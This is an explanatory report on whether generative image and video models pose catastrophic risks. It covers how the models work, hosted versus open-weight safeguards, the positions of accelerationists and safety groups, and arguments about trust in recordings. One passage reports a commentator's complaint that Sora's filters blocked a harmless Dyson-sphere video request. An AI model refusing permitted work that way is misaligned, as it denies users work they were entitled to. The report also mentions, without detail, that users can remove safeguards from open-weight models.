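# Whether generative video and image models pose catastrophic risks

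## What the models do and what counts as a catastrophe

Generative media models are AI systems that produce images, video or sound from a text prompt or from other media, such as an uploaded photograph. Their pictures and clips take little time to make and can pass for camera recordings. The field is now an industry, though *Image Generation Models* (Shirvani, 2026) describes it as a research niche until 2014. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) reports that the company's image products generate more than 3 billion pictures a week.

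People use generative video and image models to swindle companies and humiliate individuals with deepfakes, which are realistic media that show a real person or event falsely. In this report, a harm counts as a catastrophe only if it involves mass death, damage on a national scale, or the lasting loss of a society's ability to govern itself.

Whether generative image and video models pose catastrophic risks depends partly on their design. A model that looks up how something works and then draws a labelled diagram of it poses a different kind of hazard from one that only draws what a prompt describes.

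### From noise to video

The first design to produce convincing pictures was the generative adversarial network, in which one network makes images while a second is trained to distinguish them from real ones. The first network learns only from a single score for realism, and training is often unstable. Researchers have largely switched to diffusion models. *Evolution of Video Generative Foundations* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counted papers at the top computer-vision conferences. Those on adversarial networks peaked at 69 in a year and fell to 21 by 2025, while those on diffusion models reached 321.

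A diffusion model learns by undoing damage. Engineers take a real image or video, add random noise to it, and train a network to work out what noise they added. Hu and colleagues give the quantity that training tries to make small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c)\rVert^2\right]$$

Here $z_t$ is the compressed video after $t$ steps of added noise, $c$ is the text caption, $\epsilon$ is the noise that the engineers added, and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's estimate of that noise. The formula is the average squared error of the estimate. A network that estimates the noise well at every noise level can start from pure static and remove noise a little at a time until it produces a video of something that never happened.

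OpenAI's *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024) outlines how the company's video model, Sora, works. Twenty seconds of high-definition video at 30 frames a second contains about 3.7 billion numbers, too many to handle directly, so one network first compresses the video in both space and time. The system then cuts the compressed video into patches, each covering a small area of the picture over a short stretch of time. These patches play the same role as tokens, or fragments of words, in a language model. To make a new video, Sora fills a grid with random patches and removes the noise over many steps, guided by the prompt. A decoder then turns the cleaned patches back into pixels. The same procedure makes still images, since an image is a video with one frame.

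Sora works on many frames at once. According to OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024), this is why a person who goes out of view usually looks the same when they return. Working this way takes a lot of computation, which is one reason clips are still short. In the most direct version of the method, the network compares every patch of the video with every other, so a clip twice as long needs roughly four times as many comparisons. Short clips can still deceive people, because a fake order from a head of state fits easily into fifteen seconds.

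OpenAI's aim for Sora went beyond film-making. The company argued that larger video models were a promising route to general simulators of the physical world, even though Sora failed at basic things such as how glass shatters. A model that predicts how a scene continues has to learn something about how objects move, and Sora could keep track of hidden objects and show a burger with a bite missing after somebody bit it.

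### Pictures from a language model

The main alternative to diffusion treats a picture as a kind of text. As Shirvani explains, one network first converts the image into a grid of codes from a fixed list, rather like describing a mosaic by the catalogue number of each tile. A second network learns to predict each code from the ones before it. In symbols, the probability of a whole image $y$ with $N$ codes is

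$$p(y) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} p(y_i \mid y_{<i})$$

which is also how a language model writes a sentence, one token after another. The technical word is autoregressive. Producing codes in sequence can be slow at high resolution, but the shared format makes it possible for one network to handle words and pictures together.

OpenAI took this route in March 2025 with GPT-4o, then one of its main chat models. Before that, ChatGPT passed picture requests to a separate diffusion model, DALL·E. GPT-4o rewrote the user's prompt in more detail and sent DALL·E only that text, as the newsletter Interconnects described. The new generator was part of GPT-4o itself. In the *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025), OpenAI stated that the generator could use everything the model knows when it draws, and acknowledged that the change brought new risks along with the new abilities. So a network that can explain a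 chemical process in words may also be able to put the explanation into a chart.

ChatGPT Images 2.0, released in April 2026, added a "thinking mode" that prepares before drawing. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) says that in this mode the system reasons about the request, searches the live web, and can make several images from one prompt. If a user wants a poster of this week's tide times at a harbour, thinking mode can look them up, whereas a generator without search would invent plausible numbers. People outside the company don't know whether the system then produces the picture by diffusion, token-by-token prediction or a mixture. The Next Web's *OpenAI's new image model reasons before it draws* (2026) reports that OpenAI declined to specify and offered only the phrase "GPT for images".

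Google's Gemini Omni Flash brings video into the same kind of system. It takes text, images, sound and video as input and returns video with sound, and users can edit a clip through conversation. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash* (2026), the model's public data sheet, lists it as "transformer-based". This doesn't show whether it uses diffusion, because a transformer is a type of network, and Sora used one to do diffusion. The data sheet also lists complex motion, accurate lettering and consistency across edits as remaining difficulties.

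These products can blur the distinction between generating images and understanding them, which matters for judging danger. Generation turns a description into pixels, while understanding turns pixels into a description, an answer or a verdict. Skill at generation does not prove skill at understanding, and a flawless video of a laboratory is no evidence that the model can explain what the equipment does. Images 2.0 uses one model to generate an image and a separate safety model, which can process both text and images, to inspect it. Someone who calls an "image model" dangerous may therefore mean the realism of the picture, the knowledge behind it, or the search engine attached to the model.

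### What is on offer at the end of 2026

OpenAI closed the Sora app and website on April 26, 2026, and its notice *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* said outside developers would lose access on September 24. Cost was a large part of the reason. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* reports that the Sora team had proposed training a new video model and the company balked at the expense. It also notes that Sora 2 Pro had slipped to 19th place on one leaderboard. The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* has since reported plans to bring Sora back, but it remained unavailable as of early December.

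Other companies have filled the gap left by OpenAI's exit. In mid-November, DoNews' *实测｜想做AI视频，不知道用哪款模型？*, a Chinese comparison of video tools, reported that Google's Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash had topped both video rankings on Arena, a site where people vote between outputs without knowing which model made them. Most of the other systems it discussed are Chinese: Kling 4.0, ByteDance's Seedance 2.5, Vidu Q4 Preview and Alibaba's Wan 3.0. Kling's business had just raised money at a valuation of about $18 billion, so OpenAI's exit is weak evidence that the field is struggling. Arena's table for November 9–15, as reproduced in IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), had two versions of Seedance in sixth and seventh place and Wan 3.0 in eighth.

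For still images, OpenAI's current product is ChatGPT Images 2.5, and Google was its closest rival for much of the year. The highest-ranked Chinese image model, ByteDance's Seedream 5.5, entered Arena's list in 11th place at the end of November, according to a table from IT之家. All these rankings measure what voters like, not how well a clip would fool someone who had no reason to suspect it.

The category of video models is also becoming harder to define, because general-purpose AI agents that are not video models now make videos by writing animation code and operating other software. DoNews' *AI视频生成没有「终局」* (2026) describes an experiment in which a video creator gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra one open-ended instruction. The agent researched the subject, wrote a script, produced narration in a cloned voice, added an artificial presenter and edited everything into a finished film.

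A model's risk depends less on its rank than on who controls it. Images 2.0 is a hosted service, meaning the model runs on OpenAI's computers and users only send requests and receive results. OpenAI can therefore intervene at several points. Classifiers can refuse a prompt before the model starts generating an image. The safety model checks the text and images that go in, and the finished picture before the user sees it. OpenAI can also review conversations later and suspend accounts. A host can also withhold an ability the model already has, as Google did with Gemini Omni Flash's ability to change what a person in a video says, or shut down the service entirely, as happened with Sora.

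None of this applies to an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, run and alter. The developer may ship it with filters, but users can remove them, and the developer cannot change or recall copies that people have already downloaded. Hu and colleagues single out Wan and HunyuanVideo among the open systems. Open models used to lag well behind closed ones, but that is no longer a safe assumption for video. *Best AI Video Generation Models in 2026* (gen-ai.news, 2026) summarises a November ranking, based on blind votes, that put at least one open-weight model in the top three for quality, in a field where built-in sound and clips of 15 to 30 seconds are now standard. A safeguard that exists only on a company's servers therefore limits casual users, but someone with a decent computer and a strong motive can use an open model instead.

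### A test for catastrophe

Laws and company frameworks use different numerical thresholds to define "catastrophic". Three simpler questions are mostly enough to sort cases: how many people or how much of a country the harm reaches, how fast it arrives compared with the time people need to notice and respond, and whether they can repair the damage afterwards.

An outcome counts as a catastrophe only if it is both very large and hard to reverse. Speed is more of an aggravating factor than a requirement. A fast harm leaves no time for correction, but many small harms can also end in disaster if they slowly wear down a country's institutions (a cumulative catastrophe).

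A company can lose its savings in an afternoon if an employee obeys a faked boss on a video call. It may never recover the money, and it may go out of business. This is a serious crime, but it is far from a catastrophe because the harm is limited to the company's owners, staff and creditors.

Sexual deepfakes of a million people would be a much harder case to classify. The harm to each victim can be close to permanent, since nobody can recall an image once copies are in circulation. The definition excludes this case because the society around the victims still works. Legislators can ban the tools, police can pursue the makers, and platforms can take the material down. A reader could reasonably draw the line elsewhere and count severe harm to a million people as catastrophic whatever the state of the institutions. The definition separates harms by kind, so excluding this one doesn't mean that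 it matters less or should be addressed later.

The third case is a war that a government starts because it believed a fake. A war between large states clearly qualifies as a catastrophe, because it would cause enormous numbers of deaths, possibly within hours, that could not be undone. How much to blame the model is a separate question, because forged evidence and false alarms are far older than AI, and a fake starts a war only if many people and procedures also fail. Only the model's marginal risk counts against it, meaning the risk it adds beyond what people could already do with other tools.

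There are four main routes by which a generative media model might add to the risk of such an outcome:

1. Hazardous instructions could reach a novice as images, for instance as an accurate infographic on making a toxin, a possibility that led OpenAI to put biological safeguards on Images 2.0.
2. A convincing fake of an attack, an order or a bank failure could set off a sudden crisis, in which leaders or crowds do something irreversible before anyone exposes it.
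3. A long accumulation of fakes could destroy trust in recordings as evidence, until courts, journalists and voters can no longer establish what the powerful have done.
4. Video models could be a step toward general AI, as OpenAI suggested when it called world simulation "an important milestone" on that path, in which case the danger would come from the later systems and not from any video.

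## What accelerationist and safety-focused commentators claim

Much of the public argument about AI risk is between two loose camps. Accelerationists want companies to develop AI as fast as possible and think most calls for restraint do more harm than good. Safety-focused commentators think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and that this risk should determine how companies build it. Fake video is a side issue for most people in both camps, and the safety-focused camp is divided over it. Some of that camp's best-known organisations have campaigned to ban deepfakes, while one of its most prolific writers is delighted with video generators.

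### The accelerationist argument

The fullest accelerationist text that touches on fake media is a June 2023 essay by the investor Marc Andreessen, published by his venture capital firm, a16z. Andreessen rejects the fears that AI will kill everyone, ruin society with harmful content, take all the jobs, or cause crippling inequality, but he accepts that it will help bad people do bad things.

Fake media comes up under two of these headings, and he treats it very differently in each. As "misinformation" it belongs to the fear that AI will ruin society, and there his argument is about censorship. It runs roughly as follows:

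1. Any platform that carries or generates speech will have some restrictions, and nearly every society agrees on a few of them, such as those on child pornography and incitement to violence.
2. Once a system for restricting content exists, government agencies and activist groups push to extend it to whatever speech they dislike. Andreessen says he watched this happen to social media over a decade.
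3. AI will probably become "the control layer for everything in the world", so rules on what it may generate will matter even more than rules on social media posts.
4. People should therefore resist attempts to restrict AI's output in the name of protecting society.

Andreessen grants that AI will make it easier for criminals, terrorists and hostile governments to do harm, but he opposes holding the technology back. He argues that AI is mathematics and code that anyone can learn, so stopping its spread would take something like a world government watching every computer. He adds that nearly everything a criminal might do with AI is already illegal, and that the people whose job is to stop criminals can use AI too. To counter criminals' use of fake video, he proposes cryptographic signatures. A camera or news agency would attach to each file a code that only the holder of a secret key could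 have produced, and anyone could then check that nobody had altered the file since.

Signatures can be used to authenticate a genuine recording, but a missing signature proves very little, because plenty of genuine footage has none. For example, someone who films an air strike on an old phone would have an unsigned video, just as a forger would.

A bigger difficulty with treating fakes under two headings is that one fake can fall under both. A fake video of a president announcing a missile launch is false speech, which Andreessen expects censors to use as a pretext, and plausibly also a crime, which he wants the authorities to prevent. He gives no rule for deciding which treatment applies, and he doesn't estimate the size of the harm he concedes. Prosecution is a reasonable response to fraud but a poor one to irreversible harm, so for catastrophes his case depends entirely on prevention and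 AI-assisted defence working in time.

Accelerationists have added little to this since. There seems to be no sustained accelerationist argument about video generators in particular, either from Andreessen or from Guillaume Verdon, the physicist who helped found "effective accelerationism" under the name Beff Jezos. Perhaps they see no need for one, since the 2023 argument would cover any kind of content. The most relevant remark on Andreessen's side of the debate came from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who appeared as a guest on the a16z podcast in October 2025, shortly after the launch of Sora 2. According to *Sam Altman* (Çıtak, 2025), he expected "some really bad stuff to happen because of the technology", including deepfakes.

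### A good generator and a bad feed

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a long-running newsletter on AI, thinks it would be highly unwise to build superhuman AI any time soon, but he congratulated the Sora 2 team when he reviewed the model in October 2025. He thought people should be free to make things with it, including tasteless satire, and he approved of OpenAI's rule that public figures must opt in before anyone can use their likeness. If anything, he found the company overcautious. Its filters blocked his request for a time-lapse, set to uplifting music, of the construction of a Dyson sphere, a hypothetical shell of solar collectors around a star.

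Mowshowitz is fairly calm about propaganda because he considers misinformation mainly a demand-side problem, a view some social scientists have argued in more detail. People look for material that supports their own side and don't much mind its format. If that's right, a better generator adds little, because a crude meme or an old photograph with a false caption already meets that demand.

The demand-side argument describes partisans who enjoy what they share, but it fits other victims badly. An accountant on a video call with a fake boss doesn't want to be fooled, and neither does a general watching apparent footage of an attack. The argument is a good reason to expect political fakes to have less effect than the headlines suggest, but it barely applies to a sudden crisis.

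Mowshowitz also quoted an opposing view from Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who thought the world had "probably declared victory too early" over AI's effects on elections. Part of the reason is that OpenAI released GPT-4o's image generator only after the 2024 American election, so reassuring findings from that year concern weaker tools. But people could make the same argument after every election, because the tools keep improving. It can be tested only if its supporters say in advance which elections would settle the matter.

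Mowshowitz worries more that fakes cast doubt on real recordings, which lets people dismiss anything inconvenient as fake. After Sora 2 came out, he noticed that he no longer presumed videos on Twitter were real unless he had some reason to think so. This is one man's report, and some of what he describes is good sense. He remained mostly optimistic that careful people would cope where it mattered if they stayed constantly vigilant.

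He was angry about the app that OpenAI launched with the model, in which users scrolled through an endless feed of ten-second AI videos. OpenAI had its own worries at the launch, as O'Brien (2025) reported for the Associated Press in *OpenAI says it’s worried about ‘doomscrolling, addiction, isolation, and … sloptimized feeds’*. Altman published a set of principles in response. The boldest was that most users, looking back over six months, should feel that Sora had made their lives better. If they didn't, OpenAI would make significant changes, and if it couldn't fix the problem, it would close the service.

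Mowshowitz didn't believe this, because a recommendation algorithm learns from signals that arrive quickly, such as views, likes and remixes, whereas a user's verdict on the past six months arrives after the product has already changed. A company that gets a bad verdict also has an incentive to stop asking. He recalled that Elon Musk spoke of maximising "unregretted" user minutes on Twitter, and that the word later disappeared.

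He predicted that the novelty would wear off and that the app would probably lose its users as the social networks Google+ and Clubhouse had, but faster. That forecast has held up well, since OpenAI closed the app less than seven months after launch. Cost was a large part of the reason, though, and Altman's six-month test apparently was not a factor.

The worry about feeds isn't limited to Sora, because Meta had announced its own feed of AI videos, Vibes, just before. Michigan Public's *Sora gives deepfakes 'a publicist and a distribution deal.'* (2025) reports that online safety experts were concerned that OpenAI had rebranded deepfakes as a light-hearted plaything and that recommendation engines were rewarding them. One of the most popular early clips on Sora was fake security-camera footage of Altman stealing computer chips from a Target store. Altman had volunteered his face for such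 videos and the joke was harmless, but the journalist Joe Weisenthal pointed out that anybody who watched it could see the potential for malicious use.

Whether a feed could amount to a catastrophe is a separate question. Eliezer Yudkowsky, best known for arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone, wrote that short video was "not nearly the final boss". He thought "AI parasitism", in which an AI draws a person into a consuming and harmful attachment, was worse and advancing faster. As a rough test, he said he hadn't heard of many marriages that short videos had destroyed. Mowshowitz answered that short videos had surely destroyed a great many marriages and saved others, and that he presumed the net effect was negative but didn't know. Nobody has a comparable population without short video against which to measure the effect.

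Roon, a pseudonymous defender of the technology who then worked at OpenAI, made the argument that comes closest to implying that video feeds are catastrophic. He said he basically agreed with the media critic Neil Postman that video, compared with text, has a corrupting influence on how well a civilisation runs itself. But he doubted that short clips were much worse than television, or that AI-made clips were worse than human-made ones. If he is right on both counts, the damage began decades ago and generative models add only a little to it.

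Some safety-focused commentators objected to Sora because its profits might fund the development of general AI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who researches catastrophic risk at Cambridge, asked why a company that expected human-level AI within the current American presidency would spend staff time on a video app. Altman replied to similar complaints that OpenAI needed capital, that it was nice to make people smile, and that the product would hopefully bring in some money towards its computing costs.

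### The groups that campaign against fake media

Several organisations that fear general AI cite fake media as one reason for restraint. The earliest prominent example is the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, which had 27,565 signatures by early May 2023. The signatories called on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The first of their four questions was "Should we let machines flood our information channels with propaganda and untruth?" The others concerned jobs, nonhuman minds that might replace people, and loss of control over civilisation. Signatories included Elon Musk and Emad Mostaque, then head of the image-generation company Stability AI.

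The pause would have done almost nothing about that first question. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the proposal did not cover systems already on the market, which included the image generators of the day. The signatories' answer to fake media was in the letter's list of measures for governments, which called for provenance and watermarking systems and for liability for harm that AI causes. Andreessen wants something quite similar, although his signatures would mark original media rather than fakes. Both sides favour helping people tell the two apart, and they disagree mostly about whether the developer should pay when somebody misuses a model.

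Other safety-focused texts make the connection in passing. *Managing AI Risks* (2023) lists a weakened "shared understanding of reality" among the dangers to whole societies. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Risk* puts propaganda under malicious use, alongside engineered pandemics. Its reasoning is that when many people have a powerful technology, one of them is enough to cause great harm. That reasoning suits a virus better than a fake video, because the video needs an audience that believes it and then acts.

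The Future of Life Institute went much further in 2024. *The Year of Fake*, its newsletter from the start of that year, said that deepfakes were already wreaking havoc and that the institute expected much more disruption. In February it launched a Campaign to Ban Deepfakes with the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the National Organization for Women and others. In April its policy specialist Hamza Chaudhry made the catastrophic claim more plainly than any other campaigner has, in an opinion piece in The Hill titled "Humanity is one convincing deepfake away from a global catastrophe".

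The Future of Life Institute's project page, *Combatting Deepfakes*, reports that deepfake sexual content grew by more than 400% and deepfake fraud by 3,000% between 2022 and 2023. It gives no starting numbers, so the roughly thirtyfold growth in fraud may have started from a very low level. More importantly, these are harms to individuals and firms, and even a very large increase in them doesn't show that a single video could cause a global disaster.

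ControlAI, a campaign group that now works mainly on superintelligence, ran its own effort from December 2023 to June 2024. It set out the reasoning in ControlAI's *Disrupting The Deepfake Supply Chain* (2024), and the argument is mostly about where to intervene:

1. AI has made deepfakes fast, cheap and easy to produce.
2. Existing rules for the people who make them are weak, and many of those people are under age.
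3. A few companies supply the underlying systems, while billions of people can use products built on them.
4. Governments should therefore make the whole chain liable. Developers would have to show that they had stopped their models from producing sexual or fraudulent deepfakes, and that users could not easily get round the precautions.

ControlAI compares this with the way societies handle child abuse material and malware. The claim about a few suppliers is weaker now that open-weight video models compete with the best hosted ones. The proposal might also, in practice, forbid anyone to publish an open-weight model, because a developer could hardly show that its safeguards are difficult to remove. Some safety-focused people would welcome that. Andreessen, who celebrates the spread of open-source AI, would presumably see it as the slippery slope he warned about.

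Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, promoted a similar open letter, *Disrupting the Deepfake Supply Chain*, in February 2024. It shares its title with ControlAI's proposal and gathered 1,655 signatures. PR Newswire's *More than 300 international experts release open letter* lists its demands: a full criminal ban on deepfake child pornography, even where the children are fictional; penalties for anyone who knowingly creates or spreads harmful deepfakes; and liability for software companies whose safeguards are too easy to circumvent. The letter cites wider warnings that AI could do significant harm to humanity, and adds that the ability to imitate real people compounds the problem. This is more plausible than the idea that one video could cause a global catastrophe, because an AI system that was already dangerous would be more so if it could pass for anybody's boss or commanding officer.

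PauseAI, a volunteer movement that wants an international treaty to halt work on more powerful general AI, treats deepfakes as a sign of where AI is heading. One message in its *Communication strategy* is that existing AI harms will get worse, with deepfakes as the first example. But its *FAQ*, which dates from the time of GPT-4, says that current models are not an existential threat and that almost all existing AI would remain legal under the group's proposal.

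### Whether image warnings discredit the larger ones

An organisation that tells the public a single deepfake could cause a catastrophe may lose credibility that it will need later. Andreessen shows how easily a sceptic can conflate warnings about harmful content with warnings about extinction. He says the worry about harmful content branched off from the worry about extinction, partly took it over, and is now called "AI alignment". He misuses the term, which researchers mostly use for the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend, and many of those who work on that problem are the same people who fear extinction. But a reader who gets both warnings from one organisation may well judge them together.

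There isn't much evidence that safety groups have lost their audience by warning about deepfakes. No deepfake has caused a global catastrophe since the Future of Life Institute's warnings in 2024, yet the institute went on to assemble what it calls "a stunningly broad coalition" against unsafe superintelligence. ControlAI's *Campaign against Deepfakes* records that 64 British legislators signed up to the group's deepfake policy. ControlAI then began a campaign on superintelligence in March 2025. Neither group seems to have lost its audience, but their own accounts can't show whether they would have had a larger one without the deepfake campaigns. Finding out would require a survey comparing people who remembered the earlier warnings with similar people who had never heard them.

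A more visible drawback is that a movement with a broad message attracts people who care about other things. A PauseAI member estimates in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement* that about half of those who join care much less about extinction than about other risks or grievances. The writer calls the danger of becoming a general anti-AI campaign "a real one" and says the group works to keep its core message to politicians and journalists on extinction.

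Some critics make the opposite complaint, that talk of extinction draws attention away from fake media. *Generative AI is a societal disaster* discusses a deepfake of the Irish politician Catherine Connolly and argues that people should focus on cases like this, which it says Altman doesn't want and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton won't encourage. *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, a response to the pause letter, accepts that misinformation is a risk, but "not in the way the letter implies". Public attention is limited, but it isn't fixed, as both sides assume it is. A parliament can pass a law on sexual deepfakes and still hold hearings on superintelligence, and ControlAI has lobbied on both.

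### Moral panic and the slippery slope

Andreessen generally attributes all these campaigns to moral panic. He writes that people have been convinced that every technology that matters, from electric lighting to the internet, would destroy society. He also borrows a distinction from American Prohibition between "Baptists", who sincerely want reform, and "Bootleggers", who make money from it, and says the Bootleggers usually win. His example is the banking reform that followed the 2008 crash, after which the "too big to fail" banks grew even larger.

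None of this refutes any particular warning, and Andreessen partly concedes this when he accepts that new technologies have often had bad results and that a panic can form around a legitimate concern. His remaining argument is that most such alarms were exaggerated, so this one probably is too. To support that claim about base rates, he would need to choose past warnings without regard to how they turned out and count how many came true, rather than collect panics that look foolish in hindsight.

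Mowshowitz's counterexample is television. Critics warned that it would make people violent, dull their minds, crowd out other activities and let advertisers manipulate children. He thinks they were wrong about violence and basically right about the rest, though he watches a lot of television himself. His verdicts are open to dispute. Rising IQ scores during the television age, for instance, count against the idea that it dulled minds. Still, judging each warning separately is better than deciding in advance that they were all hysteria.

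Andreessen's point about Bootleggers applies to both sides. He notes that safety researchers are paid to worry, and his own firm invests in AI companies. Such motives are a reason to check anyone's argument carefully.

Andreessen asks people who fear extinction a good question: what would falsify their view? The same question applies to the claim that humanity is one deepfake away from disaster, which has no date or probability, so no number of quiet years could refute it. It also applies to Andreessen's own prediction that the slippery slope from banning some content to censoring opinion is "an inevitability". Many countries have banned counterfeit money and child pornography for decades while leaving their citizens free to publish almost any political opinion. The psychologist Steven Pinker, in a statement supporting the Future of Life Institute's campaign, says that governments should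 outlaw counterfeiting people just as they outlaw counterfeiting money.

Bans on forgery have probably stayed narrow because a court can usually establish whether something is forged. "Misinformation" is much vaguer for officials to rule on, so Andreessen's warning is somewhat persuasive here. Campaigners haven't always distinguished between the two. ControlAI exempts satire, memes and parody, but it lists misinformation alongside sexual imagery and fraud as a typical use of deepfakes.

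### Whether deepfake laws are a first step

Supporters of deepfake laws can argue that these laws would make broader AI laws easier to pass. The signatories of the pause letter wanted liability for AI-caused harm in general, and liability for deepfakes would be a small, popular part of that. ControlAI cites a British poll in which 86% supported a ban on deepfakes and 5% opposed it. Legislators who had already held developers liable for what their models produce could also adapt that law when writing broader ones. ControlAI has drafted bills for both Britain and the United States.

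The harshest objection came from within the online AI safety community. A critic of one such campaign guessed that its organisers didn't think deepfakes were so terrible and mostly wanted to slow AI down. The critic added that, without the risk of extinction, regulating AI heavily because of deepfakes would obviously fail a cost-benefit test. The guess about motives is hard to check, and it can't apply to every member of these coalitions, since actors and women's organisations have obvious reasons to care about deepfakes. The cost-benefit objection is more serious, especially for a rule that would cover open-weight models.

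Andreessen would say that deepfake laws are unnecessary, because he knew of no proposed misuse of AI that wasn't already illegal. Half a year later, ControlAI claimed that no law effectively limited the making and spreading of deepfakes. The two statements conflict less than they seem to. Existing law could already apply to a fraudster who used a deepfake, but ControlAI wanted the law to cover the company that supplied the software as well. Some governments have passed deepfake laws since then.

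The wording of deepfake definitions matters more for catastrophic risk. ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute both define deepfakes as AI-generated media made without consent. ControlAI adds that a reasonable person would take them for real, while the institute adds that their purpose is sexual imagery, fraud or misinformation. Requiring a lack of consent makes sense for a stolen face or voice, but a fake clip of an explosion at a naval base, with nobody recognisable in it, needs no one's consent. A law with either definition might therefore not cover the sort of clip that could start a crisis. Critch's letter has a broader wording, "non-consensual or grossly misleading", which would cover it. None of the three wordings is aimed at an accurate diagram of how to make a toxin, because the diagram deceives nobody.

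The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) recommends acting on the supply, demand, distribution and uptake of misinformation together. A deepfake law could reduce the supply from hosted services, and it could reduce distribution if it also applied to platforms. The best reason to pass one is to help victims of sexual abuse and fraud. It may help a little as a precedent for governing general AI, but the proposals of 2024 would have done very little to protect against catastrophe.

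### The positions compared

| Who | View of fake images and video | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Andreessen's a16z essay | Content rules grow into censorship; existing law, AI defences and signatures can deal with criminals | Deepfake laws that stay narrow for many years, or an irreversible harm that those defences fail to stop |
| Mowshowitz | The generator is welcome; demand drives misinformation; doubt about real video and addictive feeds are worse | Fakes that change the behaviour of many people who had no wish to believe them |
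| Adler | It is too early to dismiss effects on elections | Several elections with current tools in wide use and no measurable effect |
| Future of Life Institute | One convincing deepfake could lead to a global catastrophe | Convincing fakes in several real crises that officials expose before they act |
| ControlAI | Only liability along the whole supply chain will work | Abuse that carries on at the same rate through open-weight models after companies comply |
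| PauseAI | Deepfakes are an existing harm that will get worse as AI advances | Harm from deepfakes that falls while models keep improving |

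## Philosophical and social-science arguments about trust in recordings

Mowshowitz's worry that fakes cast doubt on real video predates Sora, and philosophers have developed it in much more detail. Their arguments concern the slowest route to catastrophe, the gradual loss of trust in recordings.

### Why recordings matter

Most of what people know about public events comes from what others tell them, which philosophers call testimony. Testimony mostly works because people who are often wrong or dishonest get a reputation for it. The philosopher Regina Rini argues in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* (2020) that recordings serve as a backstop for this system.

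Rini calls it "acute correction" when a recording exposes a lie. President Nixon denied for months that he had known about the Watergate cover-up, and his aides told the public he was innocent. Then he had to hand over a tape from June 1972 on which he ordered the CIA to interfere with the FBI's investigation. Even his closest defenders turned on him, and he resigned within weeks. In 2018 Junichi Fukuda, a senior Japanese finance official, denied sexually harassing a reporter, but she had recorded him on her phone. He said he couldn't tell whether the voice was his, because he only heard it through his own body. The public didn't believe him, and he soon resigned.

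Rini thinks the less visible effect, "passive regulation", matters more. People who talk about public events know that somebody may have recorded those events, so they have a reason to be truthful even when no recording exists. She suspects that false testimony has declined a good deal since recording became widespread, though she offers cases but no measurements. The effect probably doesn't extend to private life, since few people expect to be recorded at home.

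Rini therefore expects the main harm to come from "backstop crises", public rows over whether an important recording is real, rather than from people believing deepfakes. Suppose that late in an election campaign, a tape surfaces in which a candidate seems to collude with foreign spies, and the candidate says it is fake. Rini used Donald Trump as her example and admitted that, although she is no fan of his, she would have serious doubts about the tape herself. After several rows like this, viewers might trust a recording only as far as they trust whoever made it, as they do with a painting, and liars would have much less reason to fear being recorded.

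Rini argues that fake video is a greater threat to trust than Photoshop, even though people have known for decades that photographs can mislead and public life has carried on. Video is more gripping than a still picture, she says, and forgers can now mass-produce it until people give up trying to judge what is real. She also points out that people have been able to check doubtful photographs against video, but have nothing comparable for checking video itself. In 2019, for example, when a strange picture of Joe Biden apparently nibbling his wife's finger spread on Twitter, a journalist looked for footage of the event.

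Her remaining reply concerns how quickly recordings can be faked. In 2016 Trump's campaign manager, Corey Lewandowski, was accused of grabbing a reporter's arm, and the campaign said that no camera had captured it. Reporters then found two recordings from different angles. The recordings were convincing because nobody could then have faked two matching videos overnight, but that is no longer a safe assumption.

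### How much information a video carries

Don Fallis, a philosopher at Northeastern University, reaches a similar worry through probability. In Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019), he warned that once fakes are cheap and easy, videos would be "no more probative, than a drawing". His measure of information, as Atencia-Linares and Artiga (2022) in *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves* set it out, compares two chances: that a video like this would appear if the event happened, and that it would appear if the event did not happen. Writing $R$ for the video and $S$ for the event, the ratio is

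$$\frac{P(R \mid S)}{P(R \mid \text{not-}S)}$$

A ratio above 1 means that the video is evidence that the event happened, and a higher ratio means stronger evidence. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, the odds you should give the event after watching are the odds you gave it before, multiplied by this ratio.

For example, suppose that many politicians are rumoured to have taken bribes and that one rumour in ten is true. Videos appear that seem to show some of these politicians taking money. Viewers can't tell the real videos from the fakes by looking, and every fake shows a bribe that never happened. If 10% of the videos are fake, a viewer who gave a rumour a 10% chance of being true should raise that to 90% after seeing a video of the bribe. The odds rise from 1:9 to 9:1, a ratio of 81. The ratio would be 891 if 1% of the videos were fake,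 and only 9 if half were.

Viewers don't all start from the average, of course. The table applies these three ratios to people with different opinions of one accused politician.

| Belief in the bribe before watching | After, if 1% of such videos are fake | After, if 10% are fake | After, if 50% are fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (a loyal supporter) | 90% | 45% | 8% |
| 10% (someone with no strong view) | 99% | 90% | 50% |
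| 50% (an opponent) | 99.9% | 98.8% | 90% |

Even when half the videos are fake, seeing one raises a person with no strong view from 10% to 50% confidence that the politician took the money. But it no longer leads supporters and opponents to the same conclusion. When fakes are rare, the supporter and the opponent both end up fairly sure that the politician took the money. When half are fake, the supporter still thinks it very unlikely and the opponent is nearly convinced. Both have reasoned correctly, so disputed tapes could split the public along party lines, as Rini expected, without anyone being stupid or stubborn.

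More recordings would help if they came from independent sources. When half of clips are fake, two independent clips give a ratio of 9 × 9 = 81, the same as one clip when a tenth are fake. But a second clip from the same forger adds almost nothing, which is why Rini's point about Lewandowski matters.

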